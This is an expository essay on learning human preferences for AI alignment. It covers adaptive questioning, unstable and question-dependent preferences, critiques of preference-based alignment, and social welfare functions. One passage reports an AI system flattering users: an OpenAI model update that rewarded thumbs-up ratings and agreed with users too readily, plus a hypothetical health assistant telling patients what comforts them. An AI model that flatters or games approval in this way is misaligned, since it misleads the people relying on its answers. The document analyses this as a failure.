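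A common way to learn about one person's preferences is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain. Suppose a new dispatcher is equally likely to put speed first or fairness first. In the choice about the yoghurt, a dispatcher who puts speed first would choose the pantry 90% of the time, and one who puts fairness first would choose it 20% of the time. Before asking, the developer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the dispatcher says "pantry", the probability that she puts speed first rises to 82%. If she says "shelter", the probability that she puts fairness first rises to 89%. On average, 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain after her answer, so the expected information gain is 0.40 bits.

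If half of each type prefers a dark screen to a light one, asking her which she prefers gives no information about her type, even though her answer is harder to predict than her answer about the yoghurt. A rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would select the screen question, whereas one based on information gain would select the yoghurt question.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that uses this kind of selection. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user a few questions and updates its estimate of all her preferences after each answer. If she dislikes a conversational tone, for instance, it asks next about formal definitions.

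CAPE scored 80.8 on average after five questions, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of what the user wants. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5. But giving everyone what the average user wants, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 in the four subject areas, or about 75.5 on average, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

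That is much less than the saving of up to 80% of annotation costs in Stanford's lecture slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but I expect most of the benefit to come from knowing how preferences are correlated, with question selection adding a little. Selection can also do harm when developers are choosing whom to ask. Stanford warns that seeking the most informative data can leave small groups underrepresented, and suggests collecting a minimum amount from each group.

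The users in this experiment were also simulated. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the reinforcement-learning system began to refer to earlier statements they had never made, and the simulator responded as if they had made them.

### Letting a language model ask

All these methods need a prepared list of questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model write the questions as it goes along, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). For example, a reader who says she likes articles about tennis may want to follow the professional tour or to improve her serve, and the model can ask which.

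The final version (2025) reports experiments with 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling examples or writing a description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted how they would judge new cases in one of three areas: which articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and which email addresses are valid. The email task tests predictions of what people believe rather than what they prefer, because whether an address is valid is a matter of fact. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions did for articles and email addresses, and about equally good ones for stealing bread. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing a description, and often less.

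Later researchers found that models are often poor at eliciting preferences without special training. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models from 2024 and 2025 to find out a simulated user's preferences before answering. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the answers suited the user less well than generic ones. The models asked about one and a half questions on average, though they were allowed five turns. Their accuracy on the problems also fell, from 65.2% to 60.1%. Most of that fall occurred even when the researchers gave the models the user's full preferences at the start, so adapting the answers itself reduced accuracy.

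Training can help models ask users better questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on the questions that had led to better answers for simulated users. After two rounds, its answers were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training also produced large gains in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). These gains mostly disappeared when the models weren't allowed to ask anything, so the models had learned to ask better questions, rather than just to guess better. But when they could decide when to stop asking, they still stopped too early.

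People dislike answering questions, so it isn't obvious when a system should stop asking them. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) argues that another question is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the user's effort. A developer can estimate the improvement from what other users want, but the burden of answering varies from person to person and is hard to measure with simulated users, who don't get bored as real people do.

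In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model predicted their answers. The interview made little difference. The model was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person, while always guessing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person were no better than fixed ones.

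Most of the errors came from gaps in the interviews. An AI auditor checked the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas and, in 85% of them, found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The same transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 GATE results. GATE's five minutes of questions were about the task the model would later predict, while Su and colleagues' interviewer asked for stories about the person's life. On this evidence, a developer who wants to know how a dispatcher would trade speed against fairness should ask her about deliveries. The sample was small, but the results are consistent with an improvement of at most about three percentage points over knowing nothing.

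### One model or many

A standard reward model has one set of scores for everyone. Halpern and colleagues explain that this treats annotators as interchangeable, so their disagreements count as noise around a shared opinion.

Developers can test whether a split in answers comes from uncertainty or disagreement by asking the same people the same question twice. Suppose 73% of answers favour A and the rest favour B. If each person has a 73% chance of choosing A each time, independently of their earlier answer, about 61% of people will give the same answer twice (0.73² + 0.27²). If 73% of people are sure of A and the rest are sure of B, everyone will give the same answer twice. The test only works if developers record who gave which answer and people don't repeat their first answer from memory.

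The most direct alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each person. This requires no assumptions about what people have in common, but each person would have to answer a very large number of questions. Most personalised methods therefore also use data from other users and make some assumption about how people differ.

One such assumption is that there are a few types of user, and that people of the same type have the same preferences apart from noise. Four types would fit the 100 people in the earlier example exactly. Another is that everyone responds to the same features of an answer, such as detail or humour, but gives them different weights. The model can then estimate someone's weights from her replies to a few questions and predict preferences she was never asked about. CAPE can use either assumption. Both give poor predictions for someone with an unusual combination of preferences,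 at least until she has replied to more questions.

A third approach represents each person and each option as a point on a map, and assumes that people choose the option closest to them. Stanford's course slides note that this can work with fewer comparisons, but the developer has to decide how to measure distance, and preferences may not fit on such a map.

A developer can also give the model a written description of the person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used DPO with a profile attached to each comparison, and the trained models also predicted the preferences of people who weren't in the training data. The method assumes that the profile contains whatever drives the person's choices. The profiles and preferences were synthetic, so this assumption was easier to satisfy than it would be with real people. In Su and colleagues' study, hour-long interviews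 with real people gave the model almost no information about their decisions.

Personalised models are most useful when each person can have a different answer, as with explanations from a chat assistant. They don't determine where the forty crates of yoghurt should go, because the same decision affects both the driver and the shelter's residents.

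## When elicited preferences misstate what people want

A reward model treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, and that evidence can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. A person may answer the same question differently next week. The wording of the question may create the preference that it seems to record. She may do things that she doesn't think are good for her, and a system that learns from her may change her. Collecting more answers is a cure for plain inconsistency but does little about the rest. (People can also misreport on purpose, which is mainly a problem for the rule that combines their answers.)

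### Inconsistent answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeated questions harder to recognise.

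The 52 people analysed in the larger study almost never changed their answers to three easy questions. On three questions that divided the group, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six questions. (The abstract gives 10–18% for the two studies, a little more than the results for individual questions show.) The rate of departure from a person's usual answer can't go above 50%, so it makes people look more consistent than they are. If someone departs from her usual answer 14% of the time at random, two of her answers to the same question will disagree about 24% of the time.

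Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. These 404 changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. When a pop-up asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. A random utility model predicts this pattern, so a developer can tolerate a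 fair amount of this inconsistency.

Changes in a consistent direction are harder to deal with. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models became slightly less similar over time. Some participants relied more and more on the few features they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or making up their minds, in which case the later answers are better, and their choices don't show which.

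The AI models in this study also made more mistakes about people with unstable preferences. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can predict what a wavering person will choose on a given day.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in data about AI. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A reward model can't distinguish a non-attitude from a weak preference.

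In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 29% of the annotators' pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points. The paper's more prominent figure for this dataset, 36%, includes pairs in which one request was actually more harmful. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, because the consistent ones gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

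Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that annotators who rate nearly everything at 100 look very consistent because they leave themselves little room to vary. If so, a developer who kept only consistent annotators would be selecting the strictest ones. The paper leaves open whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

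### Preferences that the question creates

Averaging a lot of answers removes random wavering, but not the effect of a question that pushes people the same way every time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair, the safe bet, would probably win a modest sum, and the other, the long shot, offered a bigger prize at longer odds. The students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

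This happens because people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36 | 11 in 36 |
| Prize | 400 points | 1,600 points |
| Loss otherwise | 100 points | 150 points |
| Average result | 386 points | 385 points |
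| Final selling price | 400 points | 550 points |
| Times chosen, out of three | 3 | 0 |

In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein showed the participant how his answers could lose him points. He agreed that he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell the safe bet for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem, but he wouldn't cut his price for the long shot to 399 because he thought it was worth more than that. He still preferred to play the safe bet. He meant both answers, and no other fact about him obviously settles which one is his real preference.

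Later researchers have tried to eliminate preference reversals. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports one unsuccessful attempt. Changes in wording or in the other options on offer can also reverse people's preferences, according to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*.

AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether to ask for ratings or comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that the two methods implied different preferences 60% of the time. Choosing at random between two verdicts would produce 50% disagreement, so ties presumably account for some of this. Models trained on comparisons also beat models trained on ratings when people judged them by comparison, but not when people judged them by rating. A developer who uses comparisons for both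 training and testing wouldn't notice that the result depends on the testing method.

Asking the same question twice doesn't always expose this kind of failure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, and the developer will mistake their different interpretations of the word for disagreement about the answers.

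### What people do and what they want

Developers can watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. She eats every crisp in the house, so it orders bigger bags. It correctly predicts what she will eat, but she had been buying small bags on purpose. The pantry skips the "inversion" step, which is to work back from her behaviour to what she would want if she thought about it.

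More data about her eating won't supply that step. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that even a record of what a person would do in every possible situation doesn't reveal her goals, unless you already know something about how her actions fall short of them. The record would be the same whether the crisp-eater loves crisps and acts on it or wishes she ate fewer but lacks self-control. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either, so a developer has to bring in some psychology from outside the data.

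Social media feeds are the standard example. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger on a tweet for two minutes. People linger on tweets that make them furious as well as on tweets they enjoy. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the algorithm's top ten tweets for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said which tweets they wanted to see.

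Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, the drop for political tweets would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd, a real but not huge difference. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a bad one for politics, at least on Twitter in early 2023.

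Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook which found that the news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, although users said they valued those posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. Quick, automatic behaviour seems to be worse evidence of what people want than more careful choices.

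Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two methods that don't require a perfect theory of the mind: giving more weight to deliberate actions, such as finishing an article, and surveying a small sample of users to learn how clicks relate to satisfaction. Search engines already make a similar adjustment for people's habit of clicking the top result. But surveys have the problems described above, and better data about what users want may not be better for everyone else. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, users saw less anger, but possibly more content that agreed with what they already thought.

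### Systems that change the people they learn from

Suppose a reader would give a calm news feed 6 out of 10 every week. A feed that keeps provoking her would get 3 for the first two weeks, but by then she has acquired a taste for it and gives it 9 from then on. Over ten weeks the calm feed collects 60 points and the provoking one 78. A system trained to maximise her ratings over the ten weeks would provoke her, and the ratings would look like a success. (The numbers are invented. A system that looked only one week ahead would leave her alone.)

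Some evidence suggests that feeds can have effects in this direction. Users in the Twitter audit said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents than the chronological ones did, by 0.17 standard deviations. They reported this right after reading the tweets, so the study doesn't show a lasting change in what they wanted.

A system can also learn to please people without changing them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn in the same way to say whatever patients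 find comforting at the time.

Asking people about a preference can change it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a kidney patient's dependants should count when interviewers asked for their reasons. This looks more like two people thinking about the question properly for the first time than like a failure. Keswani and colleagues would have the AI take account of changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. That seems sensible, but a developer would need to know why someone changed their mind, which a record of choices doesn't include.

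### The case against aiming at preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better measurement wouldn't be enough. They criticise four assumptions that they call "preferentist". The first two are that people approximately maximise a utility function, and that a rational agent should maximise one. The other two are that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences. A developer can hold some of these assumptions without the others, but most alignment methods rely on at least two.

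One objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, and the reasons matter when circumstances change. The food charity's dispatcher sends yoghurt to the pantry because the shelter's fridge has broken. If an assistant learns only that she prefers the pantry, it will keep recommending the pantry once the fridge works again.

A utility function also puts every option on one scale. Suppose the dispatcher can't decide between keeping a promise to the shelter and feeding forty more people at the pantry. She would probably be just as stuck if the pantry could feed forty-one, whereas if the two options were exactly equal for her, one extra meal would decide it. Assigning one number to each option can't represent that kind of indecision. If a developer makes her choose anyway, she may pick each option about half the time, which the model will record as a tie. Some of the wavering in the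 kidney studies may be of this kind, since Keswani and colleagues' participants wavered more when the advantages were evenly split between the two patients than when nearly all of them favoured one.

Richer models can handle some of these cases. One gives each option a range of values, say 4 to 9 for the shelter and 5 to 7 for the pantry, and ranks two options only if their ranges don't overlap. A small improvement to either then leaves the dispatcher undecided, as it should. CP-nets record conditional preferences, such as "the nearest site if the food expires today, otherwise the neediest". Reward machines keep track of what has already happened, so they can represent a wish that no district go a fortnight without a delivery, which scoring each delivery separately can't. A preferentist could adopt all of these models, because they change how a developer writes preferences down and leave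 open whether the AI should aim to satisfy them.

The objection about norms is that expected utility theory gives rules for pursuing preferences consistently, but hardly any for which preferences are acceptable. If the dispatcher wants to send everything to the pantry because its manager is a friend, an assistant that matches her preferences will help her do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant instead follow standards suited to its role. For a narrow tool, these standards are specific to the task. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which presumably includes usually respecting what the user wants.

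To set these standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that principles are justified if the people they affect could agree to them. The charity would ask the drivers, shops, pantries and shelters to agree on rules for the assistant, instead of adding up how much everyone likes each delivery. They might agree that every district gets something each fortnight and no volunteer drives for more than an hour. A driver who would always prefer a shorter trip might still accept these rules. Other systems could follow other rules, so an app that plans the driver's own route could put his interests first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different agreed norms, rather than one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

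### Do the alternatives still need preferences?

Norms are apparently no easier to measure than preferences, because finding out what people would agree to also requires asking or watching them, which brings back all the problems of elicitation. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, so the answers that changed were moral judgements, much like the ones a contractualist would need to collect. Reversals also occur in judgements about the ethics of medical treatments.

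This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that talking about norms will remove the measurement problem, but it is a weaker objection to the main argument, which is about what an AI should aim at. A doctor asks her patient how he feels, but her aim is to make him well, and a patient who gives cheerful answers may not be better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still ask people questions, but about principles and about what a particular standard requires. They complain that current methods treat a judgement such as "this answer is less harmful" as if it meant "I prefer this answer overall".

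The GPT-4o update, for example, was a failure by the standard of a good assistant, whether or not users liked it. A preferentist can reply that users had a deeper preference for honest answers, which is probably true of most of them. But she then needs a reason to count some preferences more than others, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't provide one. Her view is now quite close to the view that the update should be judged by the standard of a good assistant.

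Contractualism is harder to apply when people disagree. Somebody has to choose who takes part in the negotiation, and the side that can most easily walk away may get the better deal. Negotiation may also take too long, since the yoghurt expires in two days whether or not the drivers and the shelters have agreed on a rule, whereas combining preferences always produces an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing off against another, which include a lot of ordinary software. Their argument is strongest for general assistants and for decisions that affect people who aren't using the system.

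*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using AI to help people work out what they endorse. In philosophy, reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. The idea is attractive because it allows for both people's mistakes and real differences between them. But an assistant that helps people revise their preferences is also well placed to steer those preferences, and people may find it hard to tell the difference. Not everyone will reach an equilibrium, either. The student with the two bets still wanted to keep both answers after half an hour with an expert who pointed out the exact contradiction.

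## What a social welfare function decides

Even if the food charity overcomes these difficulties, it still needs a social welfare function to produce one ranking of the options for the group. It matters whether that function uses people's rankings or their utilities, because a function that uses only rankings can't meet some modest requirements.

### What rankings can't settle

Three board members have to rank three sites.

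- Ana: pantry, shelter, school
- Ben: shelter, school, pantry
- Cleo: school, pantry, shelter

Ana and Cleo prefer the pantry to the shelter, Ana and Ben prefer the shelter to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the pantry. The majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. Whichever site the charity picks, two of the three members would prefer a different one.

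Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which in plain words are:

- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people order those two. (This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".)
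- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem says that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails only the condition about circles.

The board's rankings show roughly why. Suppose Ana and Ben together can overrule Cleo, so the group puts the shelter above the school. Only Ana prefers the pantry to the school. If the group agrees with her, she has overruled both of the others. If it doesn't, the school is at least as good as the pantry and the shelter is better than the school, so the group has to put the shelter above the pantry, which only Ben wants. Either way, one person has overruled two. Arrow's conditions then imply that someone who can do this for one pair of options can do it for every pair, which makes that person a dictator. (If Ana and Ben can't overrule Cleo, a similar argument makes Cleo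 the dictator.)

In practice, most voting rules give up independence, but in different ways. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the same 23 ballots, ranking three options, produce a different winner under each of three rules. Borda's method, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. In this example, majority votes between pairs of options form a cycle, and a third method, which breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest win, elects B.

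Giving up independence also lets people gain by lying. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter falsely ranks B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. When someone raised this problem with Borda, he reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that if at least three options can win, every rule that always names a single winner either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

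Arrow's problem disappears if people's preferences are similar enough. Suppose the board is choosing a maximum driving time, and each member likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives a proper ranking, and the middle favourite wins. The assumption about preferences is plausible for driving times but much less so for which district gets the food.

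The other way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain, including how one person's utility compares with another's. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen showed that the theorem still holds if the rule takes into account how strongly each person feels but can't compare those strengths between people. Grades such as "good" and "poor" can help, as Arrow acknowledged late in his life, but only if they mean about the same thing to everyone.

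### Three rules and the family that joins them

Once a rule can compare people's utilities, it can combine them in several reasonable ways. The utilitarian sum adds them. The Nash product multiplies them, so one person's very low utility greatly reduces the result. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility.

Suppose three people have the following utilities for delivery plans X, Y and Z. In the lower half of the table, the third person's utilities are ten times as large.

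| Plan | Utilities | Sum | Product | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10, 9, 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Y | 7, 6, 4 | 17 | **168** | 4 |
| Z | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |
| X, rescaled | 10, 9, 10 | 29 | 900 | **9** |
| Y, rescaled | 7, 6, 40 | 53 | **1,680** | 6 |
| Z, rescaled | 5, 5, 50 | **60** | 1,250 | 5 |

In the upper half, the sum selects X, the product selects Y and maximin selects Z. The results differ because the rules differ in how much a gain for well-off people can make up for a loss to someone worse off, not because any of the rules is wrong.

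All three belong to one family. For n people with positive utilities u₁ to uₙ, the score of an option is

W = ((u₁ʳ + u₂ʳ + … + uₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As r approaches 0, it ranks them in the same order as the product. As r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin. In the upper half of the table, X wins when r is between about 0.45 and 1, Y wins when r is between about −3.4 and 0.45, and Z wins below that.

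You can choose r by asking how much more a small gain should count if it goes to someone worse off. If one person has a utility of 2 and another has 8, the same small gain counts equally for both when r is 1. It counts four times as much for the person with 2 when r is 0, and sixteen times as much when r is −1. A charity's board could sensibly discuss which of these ratios to use, but it couldn't settle the choice by mathematics alone.

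### Comparing one person with another

In the lower half of the table, the sum switches from X to Z and maximin switches from Z to X, although the third person may feel the same as before. She may have answered on a scale of 0 to 100 while the others used 0 to 10. Unless the charity knows how the scales compare, it can't tell whether the results reflect her needs or her choice of numbers.

The product still picks Y, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. But its choice depends on where each person's zero is. If we add 2 to each of the third person's original utilities, the products become 270 for X, 252 for Y and 175 for Z, so X wins. The same change doesn't affect the sum's choice, because every total rises by 2. The sum therefore requires everyone's utilities to be in the same units, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each person.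 Maximin requires a way to tell which person is worse off.

In Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero point for each person is what they get if the parties fail to agree. For the charity, this could be the outcome with no delivery. The product would then reflect how much each person gains from the delivery but not how badly off they were before it, which we would expect a food charity to consider.

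One way to put people on the same scale is to give everyone's worst option a 0 and their best option a 10. A driver's mild preference for a short trip then counts as much as a resident's need for dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* raises a similar worry about treating someone who is happy with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it. It suggests alternatives such as measuring resources, or what people are able to do. The charity could count missed meals and minutes of driving, but somebody would have to decide how many minutes are worth a meal.

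The economist Yew-Kwang Ng is less worried about comparing people directly. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he defends such comparisons partly on grounds of common sense, and points out that economists need them to say anything about equality or distribution. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If one such step is worth the same for everyone, happiness has a common unit. Treating these steps as equal is a value judgement, and measuring them would be hard. But a charity that refuses to compare people can't say that a hungry resident needs the yoghurt more than a driver needs a free half-hour.

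### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi arrived at a sum of utilities, which many economists had given up on, from three premises about gambles:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
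- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. To guarantee positive weights, we also need the group to prefer one gamble to another whenever some members do and no member prefers the other.

These premises exclude the product. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 8 and which gets 2. Each expects 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each, and the group has to be indifferent as well. A group that maximised the expected sum would be indifferent, because the sum is 10 in every case. But the product is 16 however the coin lands and 25 if each gets 5 for certain, so a group that maximised the expected product would refuse the toss.

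The premise that a group should handle gambles like a single rational person is open to doubt. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it leaves no room for fair lotteries. Suppose two equally hungry people want a food parcel that can't be split, and the group doesn't mind which of them gets it. Under Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin is no better than handing the parcel to one of them, though most people would probably say the toss is fairer.

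Sen accepted the mathematics but objected to reading the result as a sum of welfare. The utilities come from a person's choices among gambles, so they reflect her attitude to risk as well as how much she benefits. Suppose we could measure well-being separately, and two people are each indifferent between a certain 25 units of well-being and an even chance of 0 or 100. We can represent these preferences by setting each person's utility to the square root of her well-being, which gives 5 for the certain option and 0 or 10 for the gamble.

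Suppose we can either give one of them 100 units and the other none, or give each of them 36. The utilities add up to 10 in the unequal case and 12 in the equal one, so the equal distribution ranks higher by Harsanyi's sum (with equal weights). But total well-being is 100 in the unequal case and 72 in the equal one, so a utilitarian in the old sense would choose the unequal distribution.

John Weymark, who gave Sen's objection a formal statement, returned to it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005). He explains that, at its core, the objection is that expected utility theory uses only the order of a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles, whereas a utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility. He accepts that some of Harsanyi's defenders had identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen overlooked, but he does not accept that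 this settles the dispute.

In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) replies that "well-being" never had a precise numerical meaning, so it makes little sense to ask whether utility matches it. If she is right, I was wrong to suppose in my example that we could measure well-being separately. Her reply defends Harsanyi well against the charge of changing the subject, but it doesn't solve the charity's problem. The theorem doesn't imply that the weights are equal. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group's ranking stays the same, so somebody still has to compare people before choosing the weights.

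### Disagreements about facts

Some disagreements are about facts rather than conflicting interests. The board members may all want the food to be eaten but disagree about whether the shelter will use forty crates by Thursday. This question has a ground truth, and combining opinions can bring the group closer to it.

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and by the Condorcet jury theorem this figure approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

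It needs both assumptions. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. If Ben and Cleo copy Ana, the group is right exactly as often as she is. And if everyone relies on delivery records that mislead them all one time in ten, even an enormous board can't be right more than 90% of the time.

Averaging people's estimates of a fact works because their errors partly cancel. But if a pantry and a shelter each want all of the same forty crates, neither is making an error. Splitting the crates evenly may be fair, but it isn't an estimate of a preference they share. Asking more people would measure the conflict more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

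Standard RLHF treats disagreement between annotators as noise. This is reasonable when they are checking whether an answer is accurate, but not when they disagree about what an assistant should do.

Settling the facts before combining preferences also helps, because people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A rule that respects unanimous preferences would let them fight, even though there may be no single estimate of the odds at which both would want to.

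Combining judgements by majority vote can produce inconsistent results. Suppose the shelter should get the yoghurt only if its fridge works and it has enough residents to eat it all. Ana believes both, Ben doubts only the fridge, and Cleo doubts only the number of residents. Two of the three think the fridge works and two think there are enough residents, but two oppose sending the yoghurt. The board has to decide whether to vote on the reasons or on the conclusion.

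### Who counts, how much, and what is off the table

The charity has to choose whose utilities to include, because no welfare function determines that. In the opening example, the shelter had the higher total only because the charity included a resident who rated the shelter 10 and the pantry 0. Without her, the pantry wins 12 to 10. Some of those affected can't answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need others to represent them, but somebody then has to choose the representatives.

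The weights are a separate choice. If the driver and the manager each have a weight of 1, the shelter wins as long as the resident's weight is above 0.2. Equal weights are the obvious default for utilities, but equal votes are harder to defend. Majority voting on two options gives the highest total utility if everybody has the same amount at stake. When they don't, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed, each person's vote should count in proportion to what that person stands to gain or lose. (Developers make a similar choice when they decide whose preferences to collect.)

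There may also be things the charity shouldn't do however large the total benefit. Suppose that publishing the shelter's list of residents would save 200 donors a little trouble, worth 0.1 each, and harm one resident by 15. The donors' total gain of 20 exceeds her loss of 15, so maximising the sum means publishing. Giving her a larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because enough donors would still outweigh her. Maximin would protect her if she were the worst-off person, but it wouldn't protect the privacy of somebody who is doing well.

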